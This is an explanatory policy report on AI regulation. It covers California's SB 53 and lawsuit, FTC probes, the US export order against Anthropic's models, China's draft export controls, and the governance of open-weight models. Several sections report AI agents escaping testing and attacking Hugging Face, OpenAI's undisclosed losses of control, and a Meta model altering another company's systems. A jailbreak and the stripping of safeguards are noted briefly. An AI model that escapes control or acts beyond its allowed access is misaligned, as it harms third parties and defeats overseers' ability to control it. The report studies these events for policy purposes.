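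SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it did not count. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) traces the gap to Governor Gavin Newsom’s 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom later signed SB 53, which legislators had weakened after industry lobbying, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

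New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer may soon have to comply with several states' laws.

**China.** Companies must pass a security assessment and file their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025, and products have to display their filing numbers. Özcan and colleagues observe that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on unexpected abilities. For example, a 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects from political content to discrimination, and for at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable.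 The rules do not apply to models a company uses only for its own research, so they would not have covered a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

**The US federal government.** Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments, though it has also used export controls to block access to particular models. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to submit new models for a 30-day cybersecurity review before release. In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Signatories commit to setting up internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors.

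The Accord has no penalties, but US law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and then misleads people about it could be sued for deception.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC has relied on that law, which prohibits unfair as well as deceptive practices. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a demand more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing material, which would help it compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi,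 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it would seek an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to change its practices. If the company broke the order, the FTC could seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

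California sued OpenAI on 16 November under a general law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state stop conduct that endangers the community. The state alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

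The unfair-practices law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. California has sued two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The penalty would be about $265,000 if the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, but $5 billion if it decided that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The order to change practices could matter more than the money, because it could amount to safety regulation by a court. OpenAI responded that every major developer faces the same problem and that the suit singles it out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT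 users.

### Can regulators check what companies tell them?

A regulator needs specialists to test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but AI developers also compete to hire them. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that EU regulators lack the means to verify what developers tell them. Developers do their own risk assessments and report their own training compute, so a regulator may receive complete paperwork without knowing whether it is true.

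Enforcement of Europe's data protection law is a discouraging precedent. Eight years after the law took effect, nearly three-quarters of data protection professionals in one survey thought an investigator would find violations. Ireland had to police large technology companies whose taxes and jobs it wanted to keep. The AI Act avoids that conflict of interest for general-purpose models by putting the AI Office in Brussels in charge of them, but it leaves most uses of AI to national authorities whose resources vary.

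However, Cerqueira Da Costa wrote in April 2026, before the AI Office could use its powers to demand documents and test models. The California case suggests that such powers can make up for some missing expertise. State investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, without having to find them by testing its models. But the investigators relied on the company's records and began only after a serious break-in.

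Outside auditors, as in the White House Accord, could provide more specialists. But if a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing auditors itself or checking a sample of their work.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Compliance costs usually take a larger share of revenue at small companies. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $50 million, but only 0.1% at one earning $5 billion. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that heavy rules can entrench established companies. They describe Europe's shortage of leading developers as a warning, though they also blame the shortage on limited access to venture capital.

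California reduces this problem by applying most of SB 53 only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but this also exempts smaller companies that build dangerous models. Thresholds based on compute become less reliable as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, well below California's threshold. Legislators can lower the threshold, but then the law will cover more small companies.

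American developers have also argued that they cannot accept binding rules because Chinese competitors would overtake them. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China has regulated algorithms since 2021 and reviews models before launch, yet its developers are close behind the American leaders. They add that the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the domestic ones available to them, to support Chinese chipmakers. A government that put having the best model above everything else would have let them buy the chips.

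China's experience is good evidence that a developer can go through a mandatory review and still release competitive models quickly. It is weaker evidence of how much the reviews that Amodei and others want would slow a developer down. A company can often fix an unacceptable answer with more training or a filter. But a test for dangerous abilities might show that a company's best model should not be released at all, and a regulator that enforced the result would slow the company down much more.

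## How can a government block access to a particular AI model?

No general US law requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two models off the market with export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was the first time the United States applied such controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. Four months later China proposed export rules for its own large models.

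### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon's chief executive then passed on to officials a company researcher's report of a possible "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials feared attackers could use the jailbreak to break into computer systems.

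On the evening of Friday 12 June, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic said this applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026).

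A customer's account may show which country they are in, but rarely their citizenship. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. It also said the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who had seen the Amazon work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. According to a report based on a single source, officials instead acted because they believed a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might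 distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

The department restored access in stages. On 26 June the news site Semafor reported a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which allowed listed American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on 1 July that the government had reversed its ban on Fable 5. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government's 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported that the order had been withdrawn by 6 July.

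A single letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off users worldwide, because both models were hosted and the company could stop answering requests. But the order also cut off American customers and threatened to keep some of Anthropic's engineers from working on the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect on staff when they conclude that such a rule locks out most technical employees at leading American developers. They say that up to 70% of these employees are foreign-born, but many foreign-born engineers have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

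### The legal basis

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what companies may send abroad and when they need a licence. Most controls apply to a published list of items. The regulations also let BIS tell a particular company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without public consultation, and competitors may not know it exists. The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

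The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers that the letter cited. One covers exports that would help military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain how Fable or Mythos would do this, and its restrictions covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. The other power, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the case more closely, but still applies only if something has been exported.

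For users inside the United States, the department relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer, for example, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the engineer never leaves Texas and the file stays on the company's computer.

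The rule makes sense for designs, because an engineer who has studied a design can take that knowledge home. It is harder to decide what a person takes home from a conversation with an AI model.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The deemed-export rule probably applies if an Anthropic engineer works directly with the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. A customer receives only the model's replies, not the weights.

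The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a foreign national does not necessarily receive technology by seeing an item briefly, and that the mere possibility of access does not reveal technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, so renting an American server to a foreign company does not count as exporting the server.

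The government's best reply is that a competitor could train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, so selling access could gradually transfer technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of distillation.

The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the machine-runnable form of a program that programmers produce from human-readable source code. Giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology. The government's argument would be more convincing against a customer who sent millions of carefully chosen questions than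 against a tourist who asked for a restaurant recommendation.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only those answers, and the letter required a licence for the models as a whole.

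US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so sanctions law might be a better fit. However, the sanctions statute forbids the president to block "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington. The company argues that access to a hosted model is not a release, and also raises the point about informational materials. The government has withdrawn the order, which makes a ruling less likely because federal courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide. They can make an exception if the government is likely to repeat the conduct. That exception may apply here, because Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

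A company that receives such a letter has little practical choice but to comply while the legal question remains open. Breaking export law can be a crime, so Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by keeping the models running while it waited for a court to rule.

### When is a model dangerous enough to restrict?

Anthropic argued in its defence that other models could already do what worried the officials. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach, under which a government restricts a model only if it would let an adversary do substantially more than existing models allow. Restrictions would be rare, since most new models resemble something already on the market.

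Under what Hoefer calls a capability-based approach, a government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if comparable models are already available. This could apply to nearly every leading model. The main argument for this approach is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is unusually dangerous may mean acting too late. It is also easier to administer than the incremental test, which requires officials to have up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world.

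The incremental test becomes harder to meet as open-weight models improve. If anyone can download a model that finds software flaws almost as well as Fable 5, restricting Fable 5 mostly harms its legitimate users. A capability-based order would still be lawful, if export law covers hosted models at all, but it would do less good.

Hoefer's main complaint is that the government never publicly chose between these approaches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, already tests leading models before release under agreements with their developers. But there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions, so a developer cannot predict whether its next model will prompt a letter.

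### The earlier attempt to control weights

The Biden administration had tried to set a general rule with the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025. It limited exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the list of controlled items as 4E091. The weight controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times the estimate for training DeepSeek's V3. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in close allies.

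The classification applied to the file of weights, whether or not answering a prompt was an export. A customer abroad could therefore have kept using a hosted model. The rule was aimed at a developer that sold a copy of its best model to a foreign company or installed one in a foreign data centre.

The control also excluded published weights. BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model too, reasoning that there was little point in restricting a model when a better one was freely available. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a developer published a stronger open-weight model.

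In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation". When the same administration wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later, the list had no working entry for model weights, which may explain why the administration used a letter instead.

### Why export law leaves published material alone

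Published weights are excluded because the Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and is free to pass on. Likewise, a physicist can publish a paper that Iranian scientists will read, and a library can lend a textbook to a foreign student. The rule protects free speech, and a licence serves little purpose once everyone has the information.

Oddly, the diffusion rule could be stricter about selling an AI model to one known customer than about releasing it to the whole world. Suppose an American developer had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations while the rule was in force. The developer would have needed a licence to sell a copy to one company in Brazil, but not to post the same file on a public website, where that company and anyone else could have downloaded it.

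The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might itself have relied on the exclusion, on the ground that Fable 5 was widely available. This argument is difficult because Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, and its customers had to accept terms of use. But the government's theory that every reply released the model's technology would have helped Anthropic, because it implies that the company had been releasing that technology to anyone who opened an account, which is close to publishing it.

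The exclusion is a policy choice, and a government can narrow it. American regulations already make an exception for files that let a machine produce a gun, which remain controlled even when somebody posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models. It would probably face a free-speech challenge, and it could enforce the exception only against developers within its reach.

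### Z.ai's release the next day

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu) published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The licence lets any company download, modify and sell the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as "the market's reply" to the order and say the timing was no coincidence. Their evidence is that Z.ai advertised "borderless access".

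That is weak evidence about the model itself. Developers take weeks or months to train a large model, and the letter reached Anthropic when it was already Saturday morning in Beijing, so Z.ai had about a day at most to react. It could have brought forward a release that was nearly ready, or rewritten its advertising. A week later, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) linked Chinese developers' push into very large models to lower costs and enthusiastic investors. Both would have encouraged Z.ai to publish GLM-5.2 whether or not the United States had restricted Fable 5.

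There is better evidence that other companies used the order to attract customers. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

Customers had been moving towards Chinese models long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, Chinese open-weight models' share of usage rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Price probably explains most of the increase, and OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider market. The order gave foreign customers another reason to switch by showing that they could lose an American model overnight.

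### China's proposal

Chinese regulators also worried about losing control of technology. In 2025 the makers of Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved their headquarters to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had been called off. By July 2026 the commerce ministry was discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

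On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement 48 of 2026. The official text, carried by the state news agency in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies could not export prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones.

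The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds in the draft's annex. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights).
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Developers would also need a licence to export a model of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and could not export one trained on the more sensitive "core data" at all. For agents, the tests include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents at once and choosing correctly among at least 200 software tools, each with minimum success rates. An agent built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work could fall under the outright ban.

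Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft names no models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, however. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the draft could still cover it because of its ranking. The draft would hardly affect the versions of these models that are already open, because it excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the parameter limit, but it would not benefit from the exclusion because its weights are private.

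The ministry promises automatic licences for future open releases and says companies could export almost as soon as they file. In its Q&A on the draft, printed in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), it also says that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence.

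China's draft is therefore closer to the abandoned American rule than to the order against Anthropic:

| | Foreign use of a hosted model | Private transfer of weights abroad | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classification 4E091 (2025, rescinded) | Allowed | Licence needed above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allies | Allowed |
| US order to Anthropic (June 2026, withdrawn) | Licence needed for two named models | Licence needed for the same two models | Did not arise, as Anthropic keeps its weights private |
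| China's draft (October 2026) | Allowed | Licence needed for restricted models | Automatic licence |

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Until the ministries bring a revised catalogue into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control, as Manus would have done. The company must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

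Six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to publish models and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account has an interest in reassuring foreign customers. Its statement suggests that registration is quick, but doesn't show how the ministries would treat a licence application for a model that worried them. Even if licences were automatic, the government would learn of releases in advance. To stop a release, it would have to act before the developer uploaded the weights.

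## What can regulators no longer do once model weights are public?

Once a model's weights are public, a government can no longer restrict the model by dealing only with its developer, because the developer doesn't control the copies. US export law also stops applying to the weights. Regulators can still act against websites that distribute the model, companies that rent out the chips to run it and businesses that use it, but each of these measures affects only some of the copies.

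### Hosted and downloaded models

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer either keeps the model to itself or offers it as a hosted service. In both cases, a regulator can give the developer orders that affect every user.

| Power | Who can act before release | Who remains after release |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | The developer, by switching it off | Download sites and cloud companies, which can delete their own copies |
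| Correct a fault | The developer, for all users at once | Each user, who decides whether to install a new version |
| Refuse a customer | The developer, by checking identities and closing accounts | Cloud companies, but only if the customer needs to rent chips |
| Keep records | The developer, whose servers receive every request | Cloud companies, which have billing records, and businesses that use the model |
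| Detect misuse | The developer, by scanning requests and answers | Companies that host the model for others, and otherwise victims and the police |
| Name the responsible party | The developer, which can also identify the account holder | Whoever modified or used the copy, if anyone can find them |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two powers with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but a business might keep the old one because an update could break software it had already tested.

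Taking a model off the main download sites is still a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, according to Bengio and colleagues, though a determined person can look for a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

Publishing a model's weights also changes how an investigation begins. California's investigators learned about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents from the company itself. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers, any records are on those computers, so investigators have to identify the user before they can request the records. Running a model this way also lets a hospital analyse patients' notes without sending them to another company.

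Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and some then use the model to commit crimes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Making such images is still a crime in many countries, but the police may have to trace an image back to the person who made it.

Finding the responsible party is harder when several people have changed the model. A developer in China might publish a model that a programmer in Brazil modifies, a French company hosts and a German shop uses to answer customers. If the model gives a customer dangerous advice, the fault could lie in the original training, the modification or the shop's own instructions. The customer can still sue the shop, which may then have to pursue the others abroad.

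Licences do little to replace the control that regulators lose once weights are public. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, which grant rights so broad that they leave little room to forbid particular uses. Even where a policy exists, American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and never agreed to. Open-source licences also rely on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright protects model weights at all.

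### What it takes to copy and run a model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored as four bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1, and eight bits make a byte). The size of the file and the time needed to copy it over a one-gigabit connection are:

1 trillion × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits = 500 gigabytes

4 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

Many households can buy a connection that fast. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive that someone could carry through an airport. Kimi K3's file, about three times as large, would take about three and a half hours to copy.

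Running the trillion-parameter model takes more equipment. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need seven chips. A standard server has eight, which leaves some memory for processing requests. The server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws about 10 kilowatts when busy.

One such server could sit in an office without attracting attention, but a large service could not. If each server handled 500 users at once, a million simultaneous users would need 2,000 servers with 16,000 chips. These would draw about 20 megawatts, which requires a data centre and a large electricity supply. Moving the file across borders is therefore easy, but running the model at scale leaves much more physical evidence.

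This trace helps a regulator find a company that serves the public, but not necessarily a small group with one harmful project. Smaller models leave almost no trace, because people can run compressed versions of them on an ordinary computer.

### Whom the law can still reach

Regulators can restrain a developer most easily before it publishes the weights. They could require it to test a version of the model without safeguards, since some users will obtain one. OpenAI did something similar before publishing gpt-oss. It trained versions of the model for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

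A regulator could also require a staged release, giving access to progressively larger groups. This can reveal problems before the model is widely available, but the developer can withdraw the model only if early users have not received the weights. Another option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this safeguard resisted later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

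After a model's weights are published, a court can still fine the developer if it broke the law. A large enough fine might make the company more careful with its next model, but it would not undo the release.

Governments can also order download sites to remove a model and cloud companies not to run it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes such a ban for models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while wrongdoers abroad would still download the model. He replies that laws against guns and copyright infringement are useful even though some people evade them.

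Someone who already has a model's weights and owns one suitable server needs neither a platform such as Hugging Face nor servers from a company such as Amazon, so MacCarthy goes too far when he says that wrongdoers would have to use one of them. He argues more convincingly that a ban would make a model unattractive to ordinary companies, which have to consider their customers and legal risks. He accepts that facilities outside US jurisdiction would remain a problem and wants the United States and China to cooperate on it.

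Businesses that use a downloaded model have the same legal duties as those that use a hosted one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that under the EU's revised product liability directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on an AI product or substantially modifies one. A company that sold a medical app based on a downloaded model could therefore owe compensation if a defect in the app injured someone. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posted a modified model without charge would probably not be liable under it.

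### Europe's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules for general-purpose AI. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, developers of these models do not have to:

- maintain technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

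Developers of exempt open models must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The argument for the exemption is that open models help research and are already more transparent. But a foreign developer that doesn't have to appoint a representative may have nobody in the EU to receive a regulator's order.

Publishing the weights is not enough to qualify. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that a licence fails the test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail too, because it sets extra terms for large hosts.

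The exemption also does not apply if a model counts as a systemic risk under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of such models must notify the Commission during development and take steps to make the models safe and secure, even if they are open-source. Early notice matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one because the AI Office can order a developer to withdraw either, but only withdrawing the hosted model would stop everyone from using it.

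The rules are weaker for people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For DeepSeek's V3, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the most dangerous modifications need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. People who make them would therefore not take on these duties, though other laws could still apply to what they did with the model.

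### The American review

The detailed framework for the voluntary 30-day review, which US officials showed companies on 4 August, covered only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

The exclusion of open-weight models may not last. At the August meetings, officials told companies they were considering whether to include them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to do so. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders had to rely on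 what people who had seen it told journalists.

MacCarthy criticises the exclusion with an example from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported framework, that decision would have excluded the newer model from the review, even though publishing the weights would make any fault harder to correct.

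One argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model achieves little if users can remove its safeguards. But a review could measure what the model can do without them, and the government could use the result to ask for a delay. Europe relaxes its rules for less powerful open models and keeps them for the most powerful, which is roughly the reverse of the reported American framework.

### Does restriction push AI use out of sight?

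*The Open-Weight Paradox*, written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI harder to supervise. People who lose legal access may turn to unofficial copies, or to suppliers in countries with weaker rules. Others may come to depend on foreign cloud companies. The paper emphasises the risk to poorer countries, which often lack the chips to train their own models. It cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics chips that AI needs.

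The argument applies to restrictions that come without a supervised alternative. If a government also offered cheap access to monitored cloud services, the paper predicts that more users would stay where regulators could see them, though people who wanted to avoid supervision would still leave. The paper favours allowing open weights and building safeguards into the chips that run them.

Its evidence for displacement comes from several places:

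- US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools.
- Free software has made it easy to run smaller open-weight models on personal computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

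None of this is direct evidence of what happens when a government restricts open weights. The smuggling case involved chips, which investigators could trace because they were physical goods. The Gartner survey suggests that employees ignore their employers' rules, but many of the tools they used may have been hosted services that keep records. Running models at home became popular while it was legal, so its growth doesn't show that a ban would increase it.

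Displacement could also increase hidden use while reducing total use. Suppose 1,000 people use a dangerous model, 600 through cloud companies that monitor them and 400 on their own hardware. A ban persuades 500 to stop, and the rest all run the model on their own hardware, unmonitored. Total use has halved, but hidden use has risen from 400 to 500. The effect on public safety depends on who stopped. If they were mostly harmless researchers, the ban has probably done more harm than good.

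The paper accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme abilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel out the gain. It also compares open weights to strong encryption, which the United States failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s because people could copy the code. The comparison works well for copying the weights file but less well for using it, because the largest models can't run on just any computer, as encryption can.

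Bengio and colleagues give the main reason for caution about releasing weights, which is that a release is irreversible. A government can lift restrictions that are driving users underground, and the developer can then publish the weights. But neither can undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Waiting is therefore more valuable when nobody yet knows what a model can do. It is less valuable when a similar model is already available to download, because a restriction would then move users to that model without keeping the ability out of circulation.

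The incremental-risk approach to export controls, which Hoefer describes, follows the same reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate when a government judges each release against the one before. If each of ten releases raised the risk of a serious attack by 5%, the total risk would rise by about 63%, even though each release looked acceptable.

Keeping weights private preserves the option to wait only if nobody steals them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A theft would deprive regulators of many of the same powers as publication would, and they might not learn of it.

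## How quickly do AI capabilities spread across borders?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best hosted models. The gap is wider in hacking and may be wider in everyday work. Once an open-weight model has a particular ability, people in any country can download it, so national restrictions on access can withhold that ability only until open-weight models catch up. Running a downloaded model still costs money, but the cost is falling fast.

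### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it looked for the first publicly available closed model with the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

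When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open-weight model. Release-day lags have gone up and down over the years. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Raschka measures the lag from when the public could first use the closed model. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the first model to reach a given level is probably longer.

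Other researchers have used different tests. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mostly rely on the group's own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Two estimates concern hacking, one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI.

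| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
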